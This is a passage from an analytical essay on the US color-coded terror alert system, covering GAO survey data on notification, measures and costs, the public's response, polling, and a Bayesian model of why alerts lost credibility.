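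The survey covered the orange alerts of March–April 2003, May 2003 and December 2003–January 2004. It missed the first two national alerts, when the system was new and officials had no experience of alerts that passed without an attack. Some important places did not reply, including California, Virginia, Maryland, the District of Columbia and New York City. The answers were self-reported. The totals below vary because some respondents skipped questions and one state did not follow the system.

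In at least one of the three alerts, 16 of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states said they had learned of the change from the media before DHS told them. Direct notification was still common, and became somewhat more so. Seventeen of 25 agencies reported receiving it in March 2003 and 20 in December, and the number of states rose from 35 of 41 to 39.

Local officials seem to have had more trouble getting notice of color changes. In April 2003, the police chief of Dover, Delaware, told a Senate committee that his department had never received official notice of a change and relied on the news. The chief in Portland, Maine, said he heard from CNN and got word from the state eight hours later. The fire chief of Arlington County, Virginia, where the Pentagon is, also said CNN was his main source.

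According to the Congressional Research Service, when the color changed, DHS first called governors and some mayors if time allowed, then sent an electronic message over a police network. It next telephoned law enforcement associations and held a secure call with the heads of large companies. It notified some business groups only after holding a press conference. DHS officials told GAO that reporters guessed what was coming when they received notice of a press conference. In May 2003, the media reported the change before officials had decided on it.

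A few hours' delay probably did little harm to security in a city that had no specific instructions to carry out. But six states said emergency officials had no time to prepare, including for questions from the public, and some local officials complained that they looked ineffective when residents called and they had no details to give.

### What officials wanted to know

GAO asked what kinds of information had come with each alert notice and what kinds would have helped in choosing measures. The table shows the answers for the December 2003 alert.

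| Type of information | Agencies that received it (of 25) | Agencies it would have helped (of 25) | States that received it (of 42) | States it would have helped (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region or industry at risk | 9 | 23 | 22 | 34 |
| Site or event at risk | 8 | 23 | 15 | 34 |
| Timing | 8 | 24 | 17 | 32 |
| Measures to prevent an attack | 7 | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| Measures to respond to an attack | 6 | 19 | 10 | 29 |

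The order of the answers is more informative than the large numbers in the "helped" columns, since almost any official will agree that more information would have helped. Both agencies and states cared most about where and when an attack might come, and somewhat less about recommended measures, which suggests that many of them thought they could choose their own precautions if they knew what to protect. The missing protocols were a problem, but even complete protocols would not have told governors whether the threat concerned their states.

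Only 11 states received information from DHS about particular regions or industries in May 2003, but twice as many did in December. Of the 34 states that used the department's guidance in December, 30 called it useful, and the main complaint was that there was too little of it. Federal agencies also relied on older material when they wrote their plans for each color. Twelve used a June 1995 Justice Department assessment of federal buildings, and eight used HSPD-3 itself.

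Some agencies and states described having to guess how to respond. One agency put measures in place at all its facilities, which spread its guards thin. Another kept its orange measures for an extra week after the December alert ended because it was never told whether Washington would stay on heightened security. Three states said that DHS had asked them to protect particular sites, some of which had closed. DHS had first drawn up its list of 145 sites for the Iraq war, without consulting the states because the planning was highly classified.

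### What changed at orange

Most federal agencies already had high security, so at orange they mainly continued or increased measures they already had in place. All 24 agencies that answered questions about these measures had guards patrolling their buildings in December 2003, and 21 increased the patrols for the alert. All 24 also ran monitoring systems, but 16 left them unchanged. Escorting visitors was the only one of the eight most commonly reported measures that any agency introduced at orange, and three did so.

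States differed more in their responses. Of the 40 that answered, 16 mainly strengthened existing measures, six mainly introduced new ones, five mainly left things as they were, and 13 did a mix of these. Two of the states that introduced many new measures said they could not afford to maintain high security all the time. For those two states, the system was arguably working as intended, since a temporary alert should let a state save money in quieter periods.

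The most common measure among states was alerting other state, local and private organizations, which 38 of 40 reported doing. Thirty-one had vehicle barriers around buildings and 30 restricted parking nearby, though many of them had already done so before the level rose to orange. Some localities did nothing, one because it had received no specific threat information and another because its emergency staff were too busy answering 911 calls.

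Agencies and states believed that the measures made employees feel safer and were a visible deterrent to possible attackers. But ten agencies and 13 states had to take people and money from normal work, and some said that more than a few days at orange drained their security staff, which they called "code-orange alert fatigue". Ridge had used a similar phrase in 2001 for the problem his system was supposed to solve.

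Nobody knew whether the extra measures worked, and DHS rarely asked. During the December alert, 33 of 40 states said the department had asked what they were doing, but only eight said it had asked how effective their actions were. DHS told GAO it asked these questions to see whether states were following its recommendations, inform the White House, and learn which costs states might want reimbursed.

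### What an orange alert cost

Sixteen of the 26 agencies reported extra costs for at least one of the three alerts. GAO calculated that the average extra cost for an agency ranged from about $190 to about $3.7 million a day. The highest average was in the ten-day alert of May 2003, and the highest averages in the other two alerts were about $848,000 and about $1 million. Departments that protected critical infrastructure generally spent the most, and most of the money went to staffing, such as overtime for guards. For 13 of the 15 agencies with extra costs in both the March and May alerts, their combined extra costs were less than 1 percent of the agency's homeland security funding for the year.

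GAO considered the agencies' cost figures good enough to show rough ranges and trends, but warned against adding them up. Most were estimates, which agencies often made by multiplying extra guard hours by hourly pay. Six agencies took some figures from their accounting systems, but five of the six had serious flaws in their financial management. Several others reported no extra cost because they had reassigned existing staff. Two, for example, closed an entrance and sent its guards on patrol. Employees may then have queued longer at the remaining doors, but agency budgets did not record that delay.

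Of the 15 agencies that had costs in both the first and third alerts GAO studied, 11 spent less per day in the third. Three said they had cut back on measures, and one of these said specific threat information had let it choose them better. Five said they had been raising their normal level of security, so an orange alert required less beyond that. If so, part of the cost of the alerts had moved into everyday budgets and would not be counted as extra spending.

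GAO had even less cost data on states and cities. Only six states gave it usable figures for their own agencies, so it used the reimbursement claims that states had sent to DHS. For the two alerts of spring 2003, the state share of these claims ranged from about $7,900 to about $8 million, and the local share from about $2,800 to about $28 million. The claims left out training and equipment, states had up to two years to submit them, and some never did. States also had trouble proving their costs. One estimated that it had spent $3.7 million during the March alert but could validate only about $1.3 million.

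Two larger estimates received public attention. On March 27, 2003, during the third national alert, the US Conference of Mayors reported that localities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week. In December, a director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that an orange alert cost the nation $1 billion a week. GAO declined to generalize from either estimate.

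The Conference of Mayors had asked its members, "What are you spending extra per week?" It gave them no guidance on what to count and did not check the answers. Only 145 of its 1,185 member cities (12 percent) replied, and cities with large bills had more reason to do so. The Conference also published the results before the alert was over. At the survey's rate of about $70 million a week, the 30-day alert would have cost localities about $298 million, nearly as much as the roughly $325 million that DHS made available to states and cities for such costs over several alerts. The mayors were asking Washington for money, so they had a reason to want a large figure, though this does not prove it wrong. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service was still citing the survey for the weekly cost of heightened alerts, without these cautions.

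The billion-dollar figure was less reliable. The director took the money Congress had appropriated to federal agencies for Operation Liberty Shield, the domestic security plan for the Iraq war, and divided it by the number of weeks the operation lasted. But agencies may spend less than Congress appropriates, or spend it later. The operation also included wartime measures, such as tighter border security, that would not be part of an ordinary orange alert.

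### Confusion over red

Officials used red only once, for flights, so the evidence on how agencies would have responded to a wider red alert comes from exercises. The government simulated terrorist attacks in two large exercises, TOPOFF 2 (short for "Top Officials") in May 2003 and TOPOFF 3 in April 2005. DHS's inspector general reviewed TOPOFF 3 and found that both exercises had produced "uncertainty among participants regarding specific protective actions" for particular agencies at red.

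Shapiro and Cohen call this exceptionally strong evidence that the system caused confusion, because the exercises followed a script and two years had passed between them. Exercises are meant to expose problems, so the finding in 2003 is easier to excuse than the same finding in 2005. Confusion could do the most damage at red, because the measures for that level included closing buildings and redirecting transportation, which would affect everyone around the agency that took them.

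When the threat level actually rose to red in August 2006, the Transportation Security Administration ordered specific steps for flights, including new rules for carry-on bags. Shapiro and Cohen doubt whether the color made any difference beyond those orders, since the agency had authority over airlines and airports and had told them what to do.

### Phoenix, Utah and New Jersey

Several states and cities did less in response to later alerts. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert in September 2002, but not during later ones. Utah raised its state level for the first alert but kept it at yellow during later ones because the warnings contained no specific information. Shapiro heard similar accounts from local officials observing the TOPOFF 3 exercise.

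New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders if the federal government raised the alert to red. Governor James McGreevey also specified when the state would opt out of a national alert, which few other places did. But the 2004–05 annual report of the state's security task force mentioned the color system only once, in passing, even though the August 2004 alert had covered the financial industry in northern New Jersey. One report is weak evidence, though, and the state may have kept responding to alerts without writing about it.

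Ridge telephoned Philadelphia Mayor John Street and advised him to close a street by Independence Hall, but Street refused because of traffic and tourism. Other cities said they lacked this kind of specific advice, but Street would have had to deal with the consequences of following it.

Some state and local alert levels differed from the national one. In February 2005, New York State's website showed the state at yellow and New York City at orange, when no federal orange alert was in force, with no explanation of who had decided this or what people should do. Another state raised its level in early February 2003 after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, shortly before the national alert that month. Twenty-two of the states that answered GAO ran their own advisory systems.

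It is unclear how widespread the decline was. Shapiro and Cohen describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GAO's survey shows no fall in state activity, with states reporting much the same pattern of measures in all three alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. But the survey began too late to capture drops after the first alert, such as those in Phoenix and Utah, and covered only the system's early years. Forty-two of the 43 states also told GAO that they followed the system or an equivalent of their own, but a state could do so without adding any measures at orange. At least one state added none because it saw no specific threat to itself.

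Doing less was often sensible. Utah had little reason to pay for extra security in response to a warning that named no location. But Shapiro and Cohen attribute much of the decline to falling trust in the alerts, not just to their lack of detail.

### Police and crime in Washington, DC

The District of Columbia did not answer GAO's questionnaire, but its response to color changes is better documented than any other city's. The evidence comes from Jonathan Klick, a law professor at Florida State University, and Alexander Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, who were studying ordinary crime.

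When the alert level rose, Washington's police put more officers on the streets, Tabarrok explains in *Terror Alerts, Police and Crime* (2005), a post on his economics blog, Marginal Revolution. According to an earlier post, *The Effect of Police on Crime* (2003), they also worked extra shifts and monitored cameras on the National Mall, the long park between the Capitol and the Lincoln Memorial. The alerts gave researchers a way to study whether police reduce crime, because they raised the number of officers for a reason unrelated to crime. Cities with a lot of crime hire more officers, so a simple comparison can make it look as though police cause crime. Klick, quoted in the column *one possible cure for the common criminal*, said that earlier studies, particularly in criminology, had found either no effect or a positive one.

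Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, compared daily crime in Washington, D.C., on high-alert days with crime on other days. They found a statistically significant fall in crime during the alerts, especially around the Mall. Florida State University's *More cops on beat reduce crime on street, FSU study shows* reports a 15 percent fall in the police district that includes the Mall and the White House.

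The study's design depends on alerts affecting crime only through the police. This is plausible in one respect, since officials raised the level because of intelligence about al Qaeda, not crime in Washington. But an alert might also keep tourists away, leaving thieves with fewer people to rob, and some schools did cancel trips to the capital. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of police from the effect of fewer visitors. The number of alerts was also small. When Tabarrok first described the result in October 2003, there had been four, covering 74 days, so anything else that happened during them could have affected the result.

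The study shows that police in at least one city did something substantial when the color changed, and kept doing it through several alerts. Any reduction in ordinary crime was a benefit that the cost estimates left out. That reduction probably depended on extra shifts, which put more officers on the street. A federal agency that only moved its existing staff told GAO that orange alerts had kept it from deterring crimes other than terrorism.

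The study does not show that the alerts prevented terrorism, because it had no attacks in Washington to measure. Its result for crime can't be assumed to apply to terrorism either. Someone who breaks into cars may give up for the day when he sees a patrol, while people who have planned a bombing for months can wait until the alert level drops or choose a city that has stopped responding to orange alerts.

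## What the public understood and did

Shawn Reese of the Congressional Research Service told the House hearing of March 2004 that in all five nationwide orange alerts, officials had recommended only that private citizens remain vigilant, report suspicious activity to the FBI and carry on with their lives "with a heightened sense of awareness". Families were expected to keep their travel plans.

Kenneth Allen, executive director of the Partnership for Public Warning, thought the advice to carry on as usual undermined the alerts. In written testimony that Shapiro and Cohen quote, he recalled that officials had raised the level before the 2003 holidays while telling people to make their usual visits and trips. He asked, "if the threat is credible and serious, why are no changes in behavior warranted?"

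### Carry on, but stay alert

Allen's question has a fairly good answer, which the standard advice left out. About 290 million people lived in the United States in 2003. If an attack as deadly as September 11, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were certain to follow an alert, the average person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 97,000. If the attack had a one in ten chance of happening, the figure would be about 1 in 970,000. It can make sense for a government to spend a lot to prevent such an attack and for most families to do nothing different. The risk varies widely, and someone who works in a landmark office tower in Manhattan runs a higher risk than a farmer, but officials could have explained this too.

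The request for vigilance is harder to defend on these grounds, because each person's effort mostly benefits others. Shapiro and Cohen accept that public watchfulness can stop attacks, and point to Israel, where alert citizens have foiled several suicide bombers. But Israelis faced attacks often. An American who watched every fellow passenger for the length of an alert would almost certainly see nothing, and might reasonably assume that somebody else would report a suspicious bag, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

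Other official advice conflicted with the Secretary's. *Risk Communication Principles May Assist in Refinement of the Homeland Security Advisory* (Yim, 2004), GAO's written testimony to the same hearing, compared the guidance for orange alerts. In his announcements, Ridge told citizens to continue with their plans. A guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which became part of Ridge's department in 2003, advised them to avoid high-profile or symbolic places and to be careful when traveling. A family planning to spend New Year's Eve 2003 on the National Mall could not have followed both.

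Yim suggested a middle course at the hearing. A person who hears of a vague threat to a sporting event might still go, but tell someone, carry contact numbers and think about the exits. These precautions take almost no effort, which suits a small risk, and they would have made the advice to "be vigilant" more specific.

Officials disagreed about how much detail the public could handle. Yim reported that an adviser at the Department of Health and Human Services thought too much information could cause panic, while too little could cause denial and apathy. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who study public warnings, had told FEMA that people rarely, if ever, get too much information in an official warning. They found that panic occurs only when people in a closed space see an immediate threat of death and cannot all escape in time. An orange alert did not create those conditions, so fear of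 panic was a poor reason to keep the advice vague. The concern that details would help terrorists change their plans was a better reason, but it applies much less to advice on what a family should do than to details of the threat.

People who looked for more guidance often found only the federal color code, which gave families no advice. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, looked at about 100 websites of state and local governments and various industries before he testified. He called the results "uniformly disappointing" because most had simply posted the code. Some towns did write to their residents. Hooksett, New Hampshire, encouraged them to continue normal activities, report suspicious ones, update their immunizations and stay physically fit.

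### Plastic sheeting and duct tape

The government gave households one memorable piece of specific advice. In February 2003, during the second national alert, officials suggested that families keep plastic sheeting and duct tape so they could seal a room and wait inside while a poisonous gas dispersed. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called these instructions "nonsensical" in a book published that year, which he quotes in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*.

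The American Red Cross recommended that families keep materials for sheltering in place, which means staying where they are during an incident. Shapiro and Cohen note that after a nuclear explosion, some survivors would receive less radiation by staying put until the fallout had decayed than by walking out through it. Few people would do this by instinct, but they may be more likely to if officials have prepared them beforehand.

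The advice to store plastic sheeting did not suit the alert well. Officials had named apartment buildings and hotels as possible targets, and people could not tell from the color whether to expect gas or a bomb, against which sheeting is useless. A gas attack could come without warning, so a household that needed sheeting at orange needed it at yellow too. Advice to store supplies therefore belongs in a permanent campaign. DHS started one at about the same time with its Ready.gov website, which recommended emergency kits and family plans whatever the threat level.

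### What the polls measured

Shapiro and Cohen report that, in opinion polls, 73 percent of respondents could correctly name the current level, 57 percent thought the system provided useful information, and 9 percent had changed their daily routines in response to alerts. They paraphrase the poll questions and date only the first figure, to March 2003. The table matches the three surveys listed in their note to the figures by order, so the matches in the second and third rows are probable but not certain.

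| Figure | Survey it probably comes from | Dates | National level at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 percent could name the level | Harvard School of Public Health and ICR | March 21–25, 2003 | Orange |
| 57 percent found the information useful | Pew Internet & American Life Project and partners | August 5–11, 2003 | Yellow |
| 9 percent changed their routines | Fox News and Opinion Dynamics | January 7–8, 2004 | Orange |

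These figures cannot show a decline, though they are sometimes read that way, because each comes from a different question. To measure a trend, pollsters would have had to ask at least one of the questions twice.

The awareness figure of 73 percent may make the system look more effective than it was. Pollsters called people in the first days of the Iraq war, less than a week after officials had raised the level, when both were prominent in the news. Some correct answers were also probably guesses. If everyone who did not know the level guessed yellow or orange, the only colors officials had used, with equal probability, then 46 percent knew it and half of the remaining 54 percent guessed correctly. The true share who knew was probably between 46 and 73 percent.

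Ridge had asked people to continue with their plans, so the 91 percent who did not change their routines were doing what he had asked. The other 9 percent would amount to nearly 20 million adults, some of whom were presumably avoiding trips that the government wanted them to take. Officials also asked people to be more watchful, which a poll about routines doesn't measure.

Preparedness would be a fairer test, because the government and the Red Cross both asked for it. Charles Connor of the Red Cross told the 2004 hearing that a study it had commissioned in 2003 found close to 60 percent of Americans entirely unprepared for a disaster of any kind. The Red Cross was campaigning to persuade people to prepare, so it had a reason to choose a demanding standard. The figure shows that many people had not acted on the advice, but it doesn't show whether the alerts had made them more likely to, because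 there is no comparable figure from before the color code.

### Why so few people responded

Critics offered several explanations for the public's weak response to the alerts, and each calls for a different remedy. If people had grown used to the alerts, officials should have issued fewer. If people did not believe them, officials needed to earn their trust, perhaps by explaining how they made decisions. If people believed the alerts but did not know what to do, they needed instructions.

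Politicians and experts talked most about people growing used to the alerts. Christopher Cox, who chaired the House homeland security committee, said in February 2004 that the system might "over time" weaken the nation's vigilance through "warning fatigue", according to Nextgov's *Threat advisories improving, DHS says* (2004). Yim warned of "cumulative apathy", and Schneier wrote that the alerts were anesthetizing people. All three offered predictions or impressions without citing measurements. Carafano asked at the hearing for research on how Americans would react to the system over the long term. In April 2011, the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security scrapping color-coded alert system* reported that studies had shown the public "paid little heed" to the alerts, but did not name them.

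"Fatigue" can also describe different problems. The security staff who complained to GAO of "code-orange alert fatigue" were overworked, whereas the public may have become bored. In the system's first two years people may have stopped reacting to each new alert, and once the national level stopped moving they may have stopped noticing it. A reader who commented on Schneier's post in September 2009 described the second problem. His employer displayed the threat level at every entrance, it had not changed since he joined, and he doubted that anyone would notice if it did. He is one person, but his account is plausible, since most people would stop reading a sign that never changed.

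Measuring desensitization directly would require asking comparable people, and preferably the same people, the same questions after successive alerts. *Alert but less alarmed* (Stevens, Agho and colleagues, 2011) did part of this for fear of terrorism in general, pooling telephone surveys of adults in New South Wales, Australia, from 2007 and 2010, with about 2,000 people in each. Even with this design, a drop in worry after three quiet years could reflect either habit or a sensible judgment that the danger had fallen. Shapiro and Cohen's evidence on the American public is more limited, since it comes from separate polls that asked different questions.

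By August 2004, about 40 percent of the public told pollsters that increases in the alert level were at least partly political. But the poll does not show that disbelief changed behavior. To show that, pollsters would have to check whether people who trusted the alerts prepared more or watched more carefully than people who did not. Shapiro and Cohen give no such comparison for the public. Their evidence that distrust reduced the response comes mostly from state and local officials.

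The lack of anything to do probably explains more of the limited early response than fatigue or suspicion does, because it would have had an effect from the first alert, before the other two had time to develop. Some evidence suggests that Americans act on a threat when they can see a specific step to take. During the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, so many people took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin that supplies ran short, and nearly 20 percent of them did not need it, according to testimony that Yim cites from Kenneth Shine, the president of the Institute of Medicine. The comparison is imperfect, since anthrax had already killed people when others began taking the drug.

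Instructions alone might not have been enough. The Red Cross had written advice for families at every color, yet most people remained unprepared. Carafano told the hearing that research on disasters shows people tend not to prepare unless they have been through something similar, such as an earthquake or a forest fire. If he was right, even a trusted system that rarely issued alerts and always gave clear instructions would have persuaded only a minority of people to prepare.

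Two kinds of evidence would separate these explanations better than the polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite. If a survey from the first orange alert, in September 2002, showed that few people responded even then, habituation could not have been the main cause. Comparing sales of sheeting and tape in February 2003 with sales in an ordinary month would show how many people acted when officials told them to do something specific. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that all three explanations were partly right, but not to rank them with much confidence.

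### Fear and avoidance in Los Angeles

Schneier also wrote in 2004 that an alert which instills dread without giving people anything to do has the effect terrorists want, because they too try to keep people living in fear. The same alerts could have bored most people but frightened a small group whose lives changed a great deal, and the averages in national polls could conceal that group.

*Terrorism-Related Fear and Avoidance Behavior in a Multiethnic Urban Population* (Eisenman, Glik and colleagues, 2009) reports a telephone survey of randomly chosen Los Angeles County residents, conducted in six languages between October 2004 and January 2005. Interviewers asked what color alert the country was under, how often people worried about terrorist attacks, and how often they avoided activities because of terrorism. The sample covered 2,588 households, according to a summary by the lead researcher,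 David Eisenman of the University of California, Los Angeles.

Eisenman and his colleagues found that people with a mental illness or a disability, African Americans, Latinos, Chinese Americans, Korean Americans and people who were not US citizens were more likely to overestimate the threat level. The same groups worried more about terrorism and avoided more activities. According to a news report reproduced by the blog Waiting for the Next Disaster (2009), 26.1 percent of Latinos worried often or very often, compared with 14.1 percent of whites, and 6.7 percent of African Americans often avoided activities, compared with 1.1 percent of whites. In his summary, Eisenman gives 8 percent for Latinos and 13 percent for Korean Americans.

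Eisenman writes that after the researchers controlled for gender, education and income, Latinos, Korean Americans, noncitizens and people with a mental illness or disability were still between two and nine times more likely to avoid activities. These ratios are large, but the baseline is very small. Even if half of the sample was white, 1.1 percent of that half would be only about 14 people, so a few different answers could have changed the ratios considerably. In every ethnic group for which Eisenman or the news report gives a figure, at least 87 percent of people reported no such avoidance.

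It is much less clear that the color code caused the fear. The researchers surveyed the county only once, when the national level was yellow and no alert covered Los Angeles, so they could not measure the effect of a change in level. People who already feared terrorism may have guessed that the level was red because of that fear. Some people who answered "orange" may also have heard about the alert for the financial sector, which was still in force when the survey began. "I wouldn't even say the problem is the color-coding," Eisenman told the reporter. He said that members of these groups expected less help in a disaster and felt more vulnerable as a result.

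The results count against one argument for using colors, which was that they would help people who did not read English well. In Los Angeles, noncitizens and members of several largely immigrant groups were more likely to think the danger was higher than the government had announced. They may have heard less about the current level in their own languages, or they may have known that the scale ran up to red but not what the current level was.

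This kind of avoidance harmed the people who did it and probably made them little safer, because the average risk was so small. It was also the response officials least wanted, since they kept asking people to go on living normally. Eisenman recommended preparedness programs designed for particular communities, a place for their representatives in emergency planning, and an office in DHS to represent vulnerable groups, all of which could be done with or without a color-coded system.

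Other research links fear of terrorism with distress, but does not connect it to changes in the threat level. In 2006, a researcher surveyed 503 American adults using the Terrorism Catastrophizing Scale, which he had developed. He told the medical magazine Proto (2016) that only 0.2 percent of them, or one person, was unafraid. He also found that fear was strongly associated with depression and anxiety, and that fearful people more often avoided public transportation or places such as malls and restaurants. Because nearly everyone counted as afraid, it is hard to tell from the survey how many people suffered badly. It also can't show whether the fear or the distress came first, since anxious people may be more afraid of terrorism, as they are of other things.

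### Newspapers and comedians

Most people learned about alerts from the news, so the public's response depended partly on what journalists chose to report. Schneier complained in 2004 that carefully vague alerts guaranteed "hysterical" coverage. By the red alert of August 2006, newspaper journalists seemed less interested in the color. Shapiro and Cohen searched the five major New York City newspapers for August 10 to 14 and found 24 stories containing "terror" and "alert", only six of which mentioned the color-coded system. They found 34 stories containing "terror" and "lines".

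Shapiro and Cohen conclude that the press paid little attention to the change of color and concentrated on the plot and the new rules for carry-on bags. This seems right, though they rely on a word search, which is a crude measure. The search also does not show that coverage had declined, because they give no matching count for an earlier alert. The editors' choice was reasonable in any case, because passengers needed to know that security staff would take away their shampoo and that they should arrive early, and they could not learn either from the word "red".

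Shapiro and Cohen also argue that the mockery helped to destroy the system. In their account, jokes and scholarly criticism reflected the public's lack of confidence and added to it. Once the alerts began to lose credibility, the media treated them less seriously, which reduced their credibility further. This is plausible but very hard to test, because the system also had real defects, such as an alert level that never went below yellow, and those alone could have made people lose confidence.

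Even sympathetic critics joked about the system. Allen told the 2004 hearing that the best description he had heard of it was America's "mood ring", and that a mood ring probably came with more specific instructions. Napolitano said in April 2011 that the colors had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics", the Los Angeles Times reported. Two months earlier, Conan O'Brien had presented a five-level "Nicolas Cage Terror Alert System" on his television show. The parody worked only if viewers still recognized a five-level terror scale, although officials had last changed the real one four and a half years before.

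## Why alerts lost credibility when nothing followed

Some police chiefs and plant managers did less with each new orange alert, even though they had good reason to take the alerts seriously. Shapiro and Cohen explain this decline with a small mathematical model of belief. Washington had to persuade states and companies to act, so an alert worked only if it convinced them that doing nothing would probably cost more than acting.

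### How an alert changes a belief

The model uses Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let A be the event that an attack occurs and B the event that the government issues an alert. After hearing the alert, a mayor should put the probability of an attack at

P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)

P(A) is her estimate before the alert, and P(B|A) is the probability that the government would issue an alert if an attack were coming. P(B) is the probability that it would issue an alert at all, rightly or wrongly:

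P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

The second half of this sum covers false alarms. If the mayor thinks the government often issues alerts when no attack is coming, P(B) is large and she learns little from an alert.

A doctor can apply the same rule to a medical test, using error rates that a laboratory has measured. Nobody had measured the government's error rates, so the mayor has to rely on her own beliefs about how officials behave. In the model, trusting the system means believing that officials would warn of most real plots and would seldom raise the level for nothing. Both beliefs make an alert more convincing.

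The mayor also has to ask whether the attack would hit her city. If the alert covers N equally likely targets, the chance for each one is roughly P(A|B)/N. Shapiro and Cohen allow for other denominators that do not shrink as N grows. She should pay for protection when this chance multiplied by the loss she would suffer exceeds the cost.

The following figures are hypothetical. A company estimates a 0.1 percent chance of a major attack in the coming month, so P(A) = 0.001. It expects the government to issue an alert before 80 percent of attacks, so P(B|A) = 0.8. The company is one of 100 possible targets, and it could spend $1 million on protection that would prevent a $5 billion loss. It first estimates a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, then raises that to 10 percent after several alerts with no attack.

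- Before: 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.0385
- After: 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.999 × 0.10) = 0.0079

| Believed false-alarm rate | Chance of an attack, given an alert | Chance for one of 100 targets | Expected loss | Does the $1 million measure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3.85 percent | 0.0385 percent | $1.92 million | Yes |
| 10 percent | 0.79 percent | 0.0079 percent | $0.40 million | No |

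The company now believes that more of the alerts are false, and that alone makes the guards a bad investment, even though its views of al Qaeda and of how many real plots the government would detect are unchanged. The guards cost more than they are worth once the company believes the false-alarm rate is above about 4 percent. Attacks are so rare that even the trusted alert in the first row would be followed by no attack about 96 times in 100.

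A narrower alert can make up for lost trust. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the measure would again be worth its cost if the government cut the list from 100 targets to 39. But the example favors the measure by assuming that it always works and that the company bears the whole $5 billion loss. If the measure prevented only half the expected loss, it would save slightly less than it cost, even in the first row. If the owner of a chemical plant bore a fifth of the damage and the neighbors the rest, the owner's expected loss in the first row would be about $385,000.

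The formula also limits how much an alert can raise an estimate of the danger, however much people trust the government. P(B|A) cannot be more than 1, so an alert cannot multiply the mayor's earlier estimate by more than 1/P(B). By January 2004 the country had been at orange about 14 percent of the time, which puts the limit at about seven. The distrusted alert in the example multiplied the company's estimate by eight, close to this limit, and the trusted one by 38, so a believed false-alarm rate of 10 percent was not an extreme reading of the record. From August 2006 the level stayed at orange for most commercial flights, which makes P(B) equal to 1, so the color gave passengers no reason to change their estimate. This calculation uses past frequency as a guide, which may be unfair to the early alerts if the danger was greater in 2002 and 2003.

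### When a prevented attack looks like a false alarm

Each time officials raise the level and the public sees no attack or arrest, people have reason to think false alarms are more common than they had assumed. But an alert that scared off a bomber would look the same to them. Shapiro and Cohen call this a fundamental paradox of terrorism alerts, because a system that prevents attacks loses trust just as a useless one does. Officials could resolve it by proving that they had stopped an attack, but their claims are weak evidence because politicians have a strong incentive to claim success whatever happened.

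Ashcroft told people in Minnesota that three years without an attack proved that the administration's policies were working. In *Do Terror Alerts Work?* (2004), Schneier replied that the three years before September 11 had also passed without an attack, and without any alerts.

No attack followed the August 2004 alert for financial buildings. American City & County's *Even specific warnings being met with skepticism* said that extra security might have prevented one or Ridge might have cried wolf, and that the public was too ready to believe the second explanation. David Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel at Georgetown University, also defended a later holiday warning, arguing that commentators should explain how such warnings may have prevented an attack. He could be right about any particular alert, but officials could say the same after every alert, including a mistaken one, so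 the argument gives a mayor no reason to revise her estimate of the alerts' credibility.

In a Fox News poll that Dana Blanton reported after officials had raised the national level four times, 48 percent of respondents still thought the system had prevented an attack, and 49 percent thought most people usually ignored the alerts.

Weather forecasters largely avoid the paradox because a warning does not change a hurricane's path, and people can see whether the storm arrives. Their data are also public, so they can explain a mistake without losing a source. Schneier adds that a hurricane warning has a clear end and gives people useful things to do, so they may feel the effort was worthwhile even if the storm misses them. Earthquake forecasters had fewer of these advantages, since they could not observe the source of an earthquake directly. The 2001 Los Angeles Times article *Don't Scare the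 Public With Vague Warnings* listed false alarms as the first harm of unsuccessful earthquake predictions and applied the lesson to terrorism.

Many weather warnings are false alarms, and researchers disagree about how much harm these do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004, and reports that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, as Shapiro and Cohen's model would predict. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found no such pattern in how people responded. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but a county's actual rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions did not match their own county's record.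 *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect "still debatable".

The surveys cast doubt, at least for the general public, on the assumption in Shapiro and Cohen's model that people revise their estimate of the false-alarm rate as alerts pass without an attack. Most people do not keep count. Police chiefs and security managers are more likely to, since they pay overtime for each alert.

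### Eight orange alerts and no captured cell

Shapiro and Cohen report that none of the eight orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Officials publicly linked only the August 2004 alert to later arrests. Those arrests were of a cell in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them. The August 2006 alert came after the authorities had already broken up a cell.

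This is evidence against one supposed benefit of alerts, that watchful officers or citizens would catch someone. Customs agents arrested Ahmed Ressam in December 1999 as he tried to enter the United States to carry out a bombing. Supporters of alerts might cite this case, but Shapiro and Cohen found nothing in the trial record or in interviews with the agents to suggest that the agents knew of any alert.

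The record does not prove that the alerts were false, because attackers can change their plans. The group that bombed Bali in October 2002 had first intended to attack the US embassy in Jakarta, but chose easier targets after seeing how well it was guarded. In The National Interest's *Do Terrorism Warnings Work?*, the homeland security expert Frank Cilluffo argues that alerts disrupt attacks in this way. His argument is hard to confirm or refute, because an alert that only moved or delayed a plot would not lead to an arrest.

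Eight alerts without an attack prove little, as a calculation with the illustrative company's numbers shows. If alerts prevent nothing and each is independent of the others, a 3.85 percent chance of an attack after each alert means that eight in a row will pass without an attack about 73 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.79 percent, they will do so about 94 percent of the time. Both a fairly good system and a poor one would usually produce the record that Americans saw. A careful observer should have given more weight to the number of alerts. Officials put the whole country at orange five times in 16 months, and a government that rarely raised false alarms would not have done that unless it was detecting a great many real plots.

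### Sharing details or earning trust

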